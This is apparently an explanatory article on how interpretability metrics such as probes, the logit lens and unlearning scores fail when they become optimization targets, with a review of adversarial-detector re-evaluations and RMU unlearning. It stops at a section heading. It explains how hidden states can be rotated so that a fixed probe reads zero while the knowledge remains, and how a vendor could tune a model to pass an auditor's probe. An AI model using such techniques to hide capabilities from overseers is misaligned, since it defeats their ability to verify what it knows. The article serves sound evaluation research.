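# What happens when interpretability-based safety metrics become optimization targets

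## Internal metrics and what optimization does to them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Researchers first used it to understand models, but in AI safety it is now also used to evaluate them. For example, a developer who wants to show that a language model has lost some dangerous knowledge can test the model with questions and also look for traces of that knowledge inside it. An internal metric is a score computed from a model's activations or weights rather than from its outputs.

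An internal metric becomes an optimization target when training, reward or model selection pushes it in a chosen direction. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), a study of unlearning in language models, notes that internal metrics often double as training objectives. But the evidence supporting a metric usually comes from models that weren't optimized for it, so experiments have to establish case by case whether it still measures the same thing after optimization.

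### Reading a hidden state

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four), and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises that vector step by step. The vector at one layer and token position is called an activation, or hidden state.

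*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes how a transformer's layers pass information along. Each layer reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, through a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back in, so that h_next = h + F(h). At any depth, the residual stream is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Information stays in it unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. Similarly, an image classifier's layers turn a picture into a feature vector, and a final linear classifier turns the features into one score per class.

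A probe is a small model trained to read a property from another model's activations. The researcher freezes the large model, runs labeled examples through it, saves the hidden states from one layer, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the saved vector. A linear probe's output is a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant, w·h + b. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether an accuracy such as 87.8% is high, and points out that probes extract a good deal even from networks with random weights. A flexible probe can also memorize its training examples. One check is to train the probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorizing, and compare its accuracy with that on the real labels. The gap tends to be smaller for nonlinear probes than for linear ones. Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the large model uses the information the probe found.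 *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still urges care about what to infer from the mere presence of information in a network.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the network and applies the unembedding to it straight away, as if the remaining layers did nothing:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm[h]·W

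Here LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step and W is the unembedding matrix. The output is a ranking of tokens, roughly the model's provisional answer at that depth. This works reasonably well on GPT-2, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it mostly fails on the GPT-Neo and BLOOM models. In BLOOM, the top-ranked token was often just the input token through more than half of the layers. Belrose and colleagues then fitted a small correction for each layer, a learned change of coordinates before the unembedding. Sensible predictions appeared at depths where the plain lens had shown nonsense, because the predictions were already there in different coordinates.

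Probes and the logit lens only observe hidden states, while activation patching copies them from one run or model into another to see how the output changes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model continues with Paris, and "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with Rome. In a third run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, but the experimenter replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to Paris, that vector was sufficient to carry the difference, and if nothing changes, the information was somewhere else. In the paper's demonstration, a patch at layer 20 changes the answer to Paris, even though the logit lens applied to the same state ranks France first and Paris only third. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim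 and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing and interchange intervention among the technique's other names. The Unlearning Depth Score, a causal score for unlearned models, uses patches of this kind.

### Losing an answer and still encoding it

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data, called the forget set, from a finished model while preserving the influence of the remaining data, called the retain set. The original motive was the "right to be forgotten" in privacy law, and others include copyright and dangerous knowledge. One exact method is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. The result is called the gold model, and it serves as a reference because it was certainly not trained on the forget set. This method requires a full training run for every request, so most work goes into methods that use less compute by editing the existing model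 to approximate the gold one.

Unlearning was usually judged by behavioral forgetting, meaning that the model no longer gives the target answers in ordinary tests. A model can pass such tests and still encode the answers. Models can also encode a correct answer and suppress it without any unlearning. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens to track the depth at which language models suppress a correct answer when counting characters.

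An image classifier can stop predicting a class after unlearning even though its internal features still identify that class. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a standard network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then applied published methods to make it forget one class. One method, random-label, trains the network on pictures from the forget set with scrambled labels. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 94% to 0%, while accuracy on the other nine stayed near 93%. The researchers then froze the features and trained a new linear probe on them, which identified the forgotten class 92.5% of the time. The network's final layer explains most of this difference. Its weight vector for the forgotten class no longer pointed toward that class's average feature vector, which was enough to stop the network from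 predicting the class. When the researchers applied the same method to the final layer only, leaving the features unchanged, accuracy was still 0% on the forgotten class and 93.4% on the rest.

The 92.5% is weaker evidence of failed forgetting than it appears, however, because the gold model scored 77% on the same probe test without ever having seen a picture of the class. The probe trains on labeled pictures of the forgotten class, and the features that the network learned from the other nine classes are good enough to distinguish the tenth. On CIFAR-100, with one class out of a hundred to forget, the gold model scored higher (85%) than the original model that had trained on the class (75%), although some of that difference may be noise because only one class was tested. Zero is therefore the wrong target for an unlearned model's probe score. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency,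 Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from another test of clustering in feature space, and recommends comparing every unlearned model with a gold model and a randomly initialized one.

Gao and colleagues propose tying the classifier's weights to the class averages during unlearning. They count it as a strength that probe accuracy can then fall below the gold model's, to 31% in one CIFAR-10 case. By the gold standard, that is an overshoot, because a network that had never trained on the class would have higher probe accuracy.

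Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, ran a linear probe on the same dataset and architecture. They got 45% for their gold model and 70% to 83% for four unlearned models that scored almost exactly zero on the ordinary test. Probe readings are hard to compare across papers because they depend on the probe and the training recipe, as the 77% and 45% for gold models on CIFAR-10 show.

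Yong and colleagues also ran a relearning test, in which they briefly fine-tuned models on five pictures from the forgotten class to see how much of the supposedly removed knowledge returned. Seven of the ten gold models reached 90% accuracy on the class, after 44 to 48 passes over the data, and the other three never did. Models edited with a method called selective synaptic dampening took 25 to 35 passes and kept more of their accuracy on the other classes. These results agree with the probe, but results for two other methods suggest that probing and relearning measure somewhat different things. Amnesiac left 75% probe accuracy, yet its models did not recover within the budget. SCRUB had 46% probe accuracy, almost the same as the gold model's, but its models recovered in four or five passes, losing all their accuracy on the other classes in the process.

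*OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmark for language models, applies such tests to the metrics themselves. One of its stress tests is quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits. For every metric in that test, some unlearned models showed more of the target knowledge after rounding than before. Rounding adds no knowledge, so those models still had knowledge that the metric had failed to detect.

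Optimization can lower a metric's reading through hiding or removal. Hiding leaves the information or behavior that the metric is meant to measure in place, while removal eliminates it, so independent tests also fail to find it. The random-label classifier is an example of hiding, because the output test failed to detect its class even though the class information remained.

A short construction by Yong and colleagues proves that outputs alone cannot distinguish the two. Suppose a gold model has a linear output layer W that sends some nonzero vector z to zero (such a vector always exists if the hidden state has more dimensions than there are outputs). Adding z to the hidden state h of every forget-set example leaves the outputs unchanged, because W(h + z) = Wh, but a linear probe that points partly along z separates the modified model from the original. The same reasoning limits internal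 metrics, since a linear reader that measures along some directions cannot detect what lies only in the others.

### Goodhart's law and the three routes

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimization can break the link between a proxy and the goal it stands for.

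- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so picking the best scores also picks the luckiest. Of fifty unlearned models, the one with the lowest probe reading probably owes part of its rank to a probe that happened to fit badly.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal in the ordinary range and not outside it. A probe fitted to normal activations gives meaningless readings once training has blown those activations up to a hundred times their usual size.
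- Causal: someone acts on the proxy without touching the goal. An engineer deletes the one direction a probe reads, and leaves a second copy of the fact in another direction.
- Adversarial: another party with different aims exploits the proxy. A vendor who knows which probe the auditor will run tunes the model until that probe finds nothing.

Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal effects, but causal effects require an intervention. Training intervenes on the hidden states that the metric measures, so it matters a great deal whether developers use the metric to select models or to train them.

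In direct optimization, gradients flow through the metric itself into the model's weights. For a linear probe w·h + b, the gradient with respect to the hidden state h is w, the probe's weight vector. Every training step therefore uses the exact direction in which moving h lowers this particular probe's score.

In indirect optimization, the metric only determines which outputs earn reward. The model produces several answers, the metric scores the activations behind each one, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely. No gradient passes through the metric, so w does not directly enter the update, and hidden states shift only as a by-product of the change in outputs. The pressure on hidden states is less targeted than in direct optimization, but it still exists because computations that score well are reinforced along with the answers they produce.

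Selection pressure acts on finished models, settings or methods when somebody trains a number of candidates and keeps the one with the best score. It cannot produce a trick that none of the candidates contains, but it favors candidates that scored well by luck. If the score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width, the best of 100 candidates will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and on average half of that lead will be error. Repeated selection begins to resemble training if each new batch of candidates starts from the previous winner.

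### A fact that turns out of view

A two-dimensional example shows how direct optimization can drive a metric to zero while leaving the information intact. A model stores a fact s, either +1 or −1, along the first axis of its hidden state, so that h = (s, 0). A later layer with weights v = (1, 0) outputs v·h = s. An auditor has a fixed probe, which does not change when the model does. The probe has the same weights, u = (1, 0), so it also outputs s.

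If the hidden state and the later weights v rotate together by an angle θ, the output is still s, because a dot product depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them. The auditor's reader does not rotate, so it now gives s·cos θ. The size of the reading falls from 1 to 0.5 at 60 degrees and to 0 at 90 degrees. A refitted reader, meaning a new probe trained on the rotated states, recovers the fact in full along the new axis.

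| Change to the model | Hidden state for s = +1 | Fixed reading | Output | Refitted reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotate 60°, later weights to match | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotate 90°, later weights to match | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotate 90°, later weights as before | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set the stored value to 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting the stored value to 0 is removal. The two states s = +1 and s = −1 have become the same point, and no reader of any kind can separate them. The rotations are hiding. To the fixed reader, removal and a 90-degree turn look identical. (An auditor who only checks whether the probe gets the sign right is worse off still: the sign stays right at 60 degrees and at 89, and then accuracy drops to a coin toss.)

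The row with the later weights unchanged should worry people who work on unlearning, because the output test and the fixed reader both give zero while the fact is still in the hidden state. A relearning test exposes the remaining fact. With the squared-error loss ½(v·h − s)², a single gradient step of size 1 on the later weights changes v from (1, 0) to (1, 1), and the output is s again. After true removal, the same step does nothing because the gradient is proportional to h, which is zero. Fine-tuning would have to rebuild the fact earlier in the network.

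A fixed internal metric gives the same result whether training erases a fact or rotates its representation to a direction the metric doesn't read. If the training loss also rewards the old output, erasing the fact raises the loss but rotating it does not.

This can be done in real networks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues noted in their 2021 framework that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, rotated a 200-million-parameter transformer this way, after replacing its normalization step with one that treats all directions alike. Its test loss of about 3.02 changed by far less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports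 a version with retraining in AlexNet, an image network used there to recognize scenes. The lower layers were frozen, their output was randomly rotated, and the upper layers were retrained. Accuracy was 51.7%, against 51.9% for the same retraining without the rotation, but the rotated layer's measured interpretability, which depends on single units lining up with nameable concepts, dropped. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) builds a theory on the fact that changes to features can be cancelled by matching changes to the weights that read them, and concludes that coordinates from independently released models must be explicitly aligned before they are compared.

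Training won't necessarily carry out a rotation just because one is possible. Trained transformers favor a few coordinates of the residual stream, whose values grow very large. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attribute this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts every weight separately. Ordinary fine-tuning also seems to change representations only a little. Belrose and colleagues fitted their lens to the LLaMA model and applied it unchanged to Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, which made the lens's predictions worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte.

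Heavier training can disrupt interpretability tools even when no one is optimizing a metric. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models for five generations on text from their own previous generation. They tracked the changes with sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features. A frozen autoencoder fitted the later generations worse and worse compared with a control trained on real text, and refitting it reversed most of the decline. In one of the two models, though, probes that used only the top few features stayed impaired after refitting, while probes on the full set recovered. Gupte and colleagues show algebraically how this can happen. After a rotation of the coordinates, every linear probe on the full vector has a counterpart with identical predictions, but information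 that was in a single coordinate can be spread over many.

A fixed reader is still useful for detecting that a representation has changed. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026) deliberately uses untrained random projections, because when a reader never adapts, any change in its output comes from a change in the representation. Testing whether the information survived that change requires a refitted reader. The gold model's 77% matters here because a probe with enough labeled examples may learn the answer from general features, so the auditor has to refit the same probe on a gold model and compare the results.

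Refitting a probe after the intervention is a modest form of adaptive evaluation, a test designed with knowledge of the method to target its likely weak points. A fixed probe is a static evaluation because it stays the same whatever the method does. Even a refitted probe is only as good as the evaluator's guess about how the network might encode the information. Refitting a linear probe compensates for any rotation of the representation, but a deep network can also encode information in nonlinear combinations of its coordinates, which a linear probe would miss.

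## Image-classifier defenses that failed adaptive tests

Much of what researchers know about static and adaptive evaluation comes from work on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input, usually a picture, that someone has changed slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. In a typical experiment, each color value can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people can barely see. Researchers have proposed many defenses since about 2015, and three large re-testing studies broke nearly all of the ones they examined. Nearly all of those defenses had looked good in the papers that proposed them, and some were internal metrics computed from the network's hidden layers.

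### Ten detectors

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. A detector flags suspicious pictures so that the system can reject them, but it doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes. Carlini and Wagner varied how much the attacker knew. An unaware attacker targets only the classifier, so the attack is the same whatever detector is in place, which makes the test static. A fully informed attacker has the detector's weights and searches for pictures that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts, which makes the test adaptive. A partly informed attacker knows how the developer trained the detector but has to train a copy on other data.

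One of the ten defenses was essentially a probe. Metzen and colleagues had attached a small network to an inner layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it to separate adversarial pictures from natural ones. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that it caught 99% of the pictures made with simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of natural pictures. An attacker who knew about the detector evaded it completely, using changes that were on average 34% larger than an undefended classifier required but still invisible.

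Feinman and colleagues built a detector that measured density in the last hidden layer, on the theory that adversarial images would land in sparse regions, far from the training images of the class the network assigns them to. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images lay in denser regions than the originals, the opposite of the prediction. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the detector worked against an attacker who didn't know about it. An attacker who did know about it still evaded it, but needed changes nearly twice as large as on an undefended network, and people can begin to notice changes of that size.

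One detector read pixels rather than hidden layers and looked for images with unusual weight on certain statistical components. Carlini and Wagner traced its success on MNIST to something its designers hadn't considered, the border pixels, which are almost always pure black in natural digits and slightly lighter in adversarial ones. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such borders.

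Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their authors believed, even against the unaware attacker. Against the informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. The best detector ran the classifier many times with random units switched off and measured how much its outputs varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. They worked out why the search was failing, rewrote its objective, and then succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported the detector as partly effective. They still called it the only one not completely broken, because evading it on CIFAR-10 required changes about five times as large, though still invisible.

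### How a test can lose its signal

Most strong attacks follow a gradient. At each step, the attacker computes which small change to the pixels would raise the classifier's error fastest and makes that change. This works only if the error changes smoothly with the pixels.

Suppose a picture is a single number x, starting at 0, and the classifier goes wrong once x passes 0.3. If the error score is simply x, its slope is 1 everywhere, and a search that follows the slope moves steadily toward 0.3. Now suppose the defender rounds the score down to the nearest hundredth. The score then rises in steps, with a slope of zero on each step, so the search never leaves 0 and the tester concludes that the classifier is robust. But the classifier still goes wrong past 0.3, for example at x = 0.4.

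*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) named this effect. The paper examined nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), leaving out those with mathematical proofs and one that claimed security only against attackers without access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly, while staying within the limits set for each defense when it was published. The gradients were useless for different reasons. Some defenses contained a step with no usable slope, like the rounding above. Others made random choices at test time, so a gradient computed for one draw misled the search on the next. In others, the computation was so long that the gradient shrank to nothing or exploded. Designers sometimes caused these effects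 unintentionally.

Thermometer encoding failed even though its designers had run an adaptive test. The method replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Because the digits jump between zero and one, the encoding has no useful gradient for an attack to follow. The designers built an attack for such inputs and measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under it. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 0%.

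Another of the nine scored images by local intrinsic dimensionality, which is computed from distances between hidden activations. The paper that introduced it did not intend it as a defense, but argued that it was hard to evade because an attack that tried to lower the score never succeeded. The score depends on which training examples are nearest to an activation, and these change as the activation moves, so the gradient kept pointing in the wrong direction. Athalye and colleagues ignored the score and made images that the classifier misread with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as natural, compared with 98% of real test images.

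Two defenses held up. One was adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples against the current network throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the usual perturbation limit, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't refute the claims made for it. The other, a similar method with weaker claims, kept 15% accuracy under a limit half as large.

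### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defenses were adaptively tested by their developers in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They re-tested thirteen defenses from leading conferences, and all thirteen did substantially worse than in their developers' own tests, even though almost all had already been tested adaptively. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results.

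The table gives some of the results from both studies, all on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

| Defense | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy after re-testing | Re-tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
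| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Adversarial training alone reaches 47% accuracy, higher than every entry in the right-hand column (ME-Net used a smaller network, for which the comparable figure is a little over 40%). Adding a defense to adversarial training had made the network less robust, although the original evaluations had shown the opposite. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the attack used in training. If the attack can't reliably find adversarial examples against the combined system, the network never learns to resist them.

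Asymmetrical adversarial training is the most instructive failure because Tramèr and colleagues thought its developers "seemed to have done everything right". In one version, a classifier picks a class, and a detector for that class then accepts or rejects the picture. The original adaptive test followed its gradient correctly, but its objective differed slightly from a successful attack. It tried to raise the scores of all the wrong-class detectors, though only the detector for the predicted class has to accept, so it wasted much of the small change it was allowed to make to the picture. With a better objective, accuracy for this version fell from 30% to 11%.

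Other defenses failed for more ordinary reasons. One happened to take the logarithm of an exponential, which mathematically leaves a number unchanged but on a computer made the gradients unstable. The defense failed once that step was removed. The Odds are Odd reported a 71.4% detection rate for a detector that relied on standard attacks producing images that are misclassified either with unusual confidence or only barely. Tramèr and colleagues made images that were misclassified with ordinary confidence, and the detection rate fell to zero.

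All thirteen defenses failed, but Tramèr and colleagues chose well-regarded papers that each illustrated a different idea, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for defenses in general. They say that some of the ideas may have merit. ME-Net's classifier, trained on pictures with random parts masked and reconstructed, kept at least 10% accuracy under attack even without the rest of the defense. They found this remarkable because the network had never trained on adversarial examples. They also point out that for any given attack, it is possible to build a defense that stops it but is still not robust. A fixed probe is limited in the same way, because a rotation of the hidden states can defeat it.

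### The norms and what they would have caught

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) turned this experience into advice and a checklist. It starts with the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Without one, nobody can say what result would refute the defense. Developers may keep a secret, such as random choices made afresh for each picture, but should assume that the attacker knows the method. One of the 2018 defenses transformed pictures at random, and its developers credited much of its strength to the attacker not seeing the random choices. Athalye and colleagues assumed only that the attacker knew the distribution of those choices, and accuracy fell to zero. If the developers had spelled out this assumption in a threat model, it would have led them to the same test.

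The tester should know the defense and try to defeat it. Such a test would have shown before publication that Metzen's detector could fail completely, despite the 99% result. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to try as hard as they can to show that their own defense is ineffective. They also warn against testing only with the attack used in training, even if it is the strongest one known, because the developer has already tuned the defense to it.

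Sanity checks take the least work of the norms. An attacker with full access can do anything that an attacker without access can do, so an attack with full access should do at least as well. In the original evaluation of thermometer encoding with adversarial training, adversarial pictures made on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access left it at 80%. The original results therefore already showed that something was wrong with the full-access attack itself. Likewise, an attacker who may change a picture without limit can always succeed, for example by replacing it with a picture of something else. The unlimited attack on the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality had a success rate of 0%, which meant that the attack's search was broken and was not evidence that the detector worked.

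Released code lets reviewers find mistakes that a paper doesn't mention. Seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 study came without code, but code for all thirteen defenses in the 2020 study was public or available on request. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that one paper reported success rates of 8.5% and 32% for two versions of an attack that normally give similar results. They read the source code and found that the paper's own implementation of the attack left out a standard normalization step, and that the detector contained the same faulty routine. Only some of the defenses in the 2018 study had code, and re-implementing defenses took five times as long as testing them.

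Evaluators still break these rules. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) re-examined a defense called Sabre, which failed once one line of its code was corrected. In the original evaluation, 100 steps of an attack had done less damage than one step of a simpler attack, which is one of the warning signs on the 2019 list. That evaluation also included no adaptive attack and listed a competing defense at 30% accuracy when the established figure was above 90%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) found that robustness tests were still inconsistent and unreliable, partly because of unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets.

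One response has been to standardize the attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the checklist and uses AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings and automatic checks that the search has finished. Using a fixed suite prevents many careless errors, but it is still a static evaluation, however strong its attacks are. AutoAttack's creators had tested it on four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied in 2020, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some completely ineffective defenses probably satisfy every item.

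### Why language models are harder to test

Researchers working on image classifiers had a well-defined problem. The attacker could change each pixel only up to a fixed limit, the network either classified the image correctly or didn't, and a computer could search for the worst case. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that most of this doesn't hold for language models. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "harmful" text, attackers can write anything, and people still find better attacks by hand than computers find by search. The 2026 version of the paper is titled *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

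Unlearning is one of their cases. It originally targeted particular data points, but for language models the target is often a whole topic, such as dangerous knowledge about bioweapons, which may be spread over many documents and overlap with ordinary biology. This makes it hard to produce a gold model, one retrained without the target data, because the developer may have neither a list of what to leave out nor the resources for a second training run.

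Rando and colleagues also describe what happens when a defense and its evaluation use the same measure. Researchers often use a language model to judge whether an output is harmful. If a developer built the same judge into the system and blocked whatever it flagged, the system would score as perfectly safe, even on prompts where the judge is wrong. An internal metric used as both training objective and final score has the same problem.

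Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, want researchers to work on measurable sub-problems and open models, with shared benchmarks and leaderboards, instead of competing to attack commercial systems that others can't re-test. For unlearning, this would favor forget sets that are small and clearly marked enough to train a gold model. Rando and colleagues make a similar recommendation for scientific work, though they also report the opposing view that the field has moved on from toy problems to real ones. A drawback of leaderboards is that developers who pick methods by rank put selection pressure on the score.

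### How far the analogy goes

In the image studies, an outside attacker searches for a picture that evades a fixed detector on a fixed network. The attacker uses the gradient through the detector to change the pixels, not the weights, so this is not direct optimization of an internal metric. In unlearning, the developer changes the model itself while the forget set stays fixed. The developer also usually wants the knowledge gone, whereas the attacker wants the detector to miss something.

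The difference in intent matters less than it seems, because gradient descent lowers a score by whatever route is available. In the image literature, defenders ran into this form of Goodhart's law while trying to build honest defenses. Adversarial training is the closest parallel to unlearning, since the developer changes the weights to resist an attack that also serves as the measure. When the attack is weak, the network can learn to make its gradients less useful to the attacker instead of becoming robust, which is why Carlini and colleagues warn about reusing a training attack as a test. The thermometer-encoded network, for example, scored 80% against the attack it had trained on and 30% against a better one.

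Adversarial training against a strong attack, however, produced robustness that held up when re-tested, so training on a measure doesn't always make it unreliable. The developer kept searching for new adversarial examples as the network changed, whereas a frozen probe measures the same direction throughout training.

The ten broken detectors can't be used to estimate how often ordinary unlearning hides knowledge from a probe, because the attacker and the developer work under different constraints. The attacker can search for each adversarial image separately, while an unlearning method has to find a single change to the weights that works for the whole forget set. But the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255, while the developer can alter every weight as long as the model still performs well on the retain set. It's hard to say which of these differences matters more.

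Success is also harder to recognize in unlearning. A misclassified picture within the permitted limit proves that the defense failed, however the attacker found it. A probe that recovers a forgotten class is much weaker evidence, because a gold model scored 77% on such a test. For attacks with no limit on the size of the change, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting how large a change was needed, because the success rate should always be 100%. Similarly, almost any network can learn a class with enough examples and training, so relearning tests are more useful when they report how much training was needed compared with a gold model, as Yong and colleagues did.

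Relearning tests also follow gradients, so they have a fairly direct counterpart to obfuscated gradients. In the earlier two-dimensional example, one training step of size 1 on the later weights restored a fact from the hidden state (0, 1). If the hidden state shrinks to (0, 0.01), the same step restores only 0.0001 of the fact. After 100 steps the output is still only about 0.01, and a tester who stopped there would report that the fact is gone. Yet a single step of size 10,000 would restore it fully, which no step size could do if the fact had truly been removed. The normalization inside a real transformer would undo such simple shrinking, but other distortions could slow relearning in the same way. Rando and colleagues note that a fine-tuning test needs well-behaved gradients over the weights, which often have a thousand times as many dimensions as the input, and that it has more settings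 to get wrong.

The image studies also suggest that a probe retrained on fresh data by the same method may be a poor held-out metric, because whatever lowers the first probe's reading is likely to lower the second's as well. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of a hidden-layer detector on separate halves of the data and gave the attacker only one. On MNIST, 84% of the images that evaded the attacker's copy also evaded the other, rising to 98% when the attacker allowed somewhat larger changes. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that ensembles of different weak detectors were not much harder to evade than their individual members.

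## RMU, an unlearning method whose objective is written on activations

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) changes a network's weights using a training loss defined entirely on hidden states, whereas the attacks in the image studies changed only pixels. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark* to remove dangerous knowledge from language models, and cited linear probes on hidden states as part of the evidence that it worked. Several other groups have since tested RMU in other ways, and their results conflict with the probe results.

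### The benchmark and the loss

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) consists of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Experts wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000. They asked about knowledge that is close to the dangerous material, or that a dangerous project would need first, to avoid publishing anything directly useful for an attack. They held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release. Models scored similarly on the private and public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public set is a reasonable stand-in for the private one, at least in multiple-choice form.

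To apply RMU, the developer first picks a layer ℓ. In Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 32 layers, Li and colleagues chose layer 7. They then drew a random vector u, scaled it to length 1 and kept it fixed throughout training. The forget set consisted of biology papers behind the WMDP questions and passages about hacking from GitHub. The retain set was ordinary Wikipedia text. The loss has two terms:

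L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

Here h(t) is the hidden state at layer ℓ for token t in the model under training, and h₀(t) is the same state in a frozen copy of the original model. The number c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets how strongly training preserves activations on the retain set. For Zephyr, c was 6.5 and α was 1,200. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the goal as scrambling activations on hazardous text while leaving activations on everything else unchanged.

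The loss pulls the hidden state of every forget-set token toward the same point, whatever the token means, and uses no answers or output probabilities. Suppose two hazardous questions have hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target c·u is (4, 3). Once training has closed 90% of the distance, the states are (3.7, 2.7) and (3.6, 2.8). The gap between them has shrunk from 1.41 to 0.14, while their length has grown from 1 to about 4.6. Each transformer layer rescales its input to a standard length before using it, so the gap matters only relative to the length, and that ratio has fallen from 141% to 3%. Later layers can hardly distinguish the two questions, although a small difference remains.

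An earlier version of the method pushed activations toward a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues found that the effect came from making the activations longer and that the direction hardly mattered, so they replaced it with a random one.

RMU updates only the MLPs in three layers (ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ). MLPs are the sublayers that process each token position separately, and Li and colleagues regard them as the place where models encode knowledge. In Zephyr, the other 29 layers keep their original weights.

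RMU directly optimizes an internal metric, the distance to c·u, but no one treats that distance as evidence of forgetting; the evidence came from other tests. On Zephyr, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. SCRUB, the best of three rival methods on biology, reduced biology accuracy only to 43.8% and lowered MMLU accuracy by seven points. RMU's collateral damage was in topics close to the target, with accuracy on MMLU's virology questions falling from 52.4% to 25.9%.

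### What the linear probes measured

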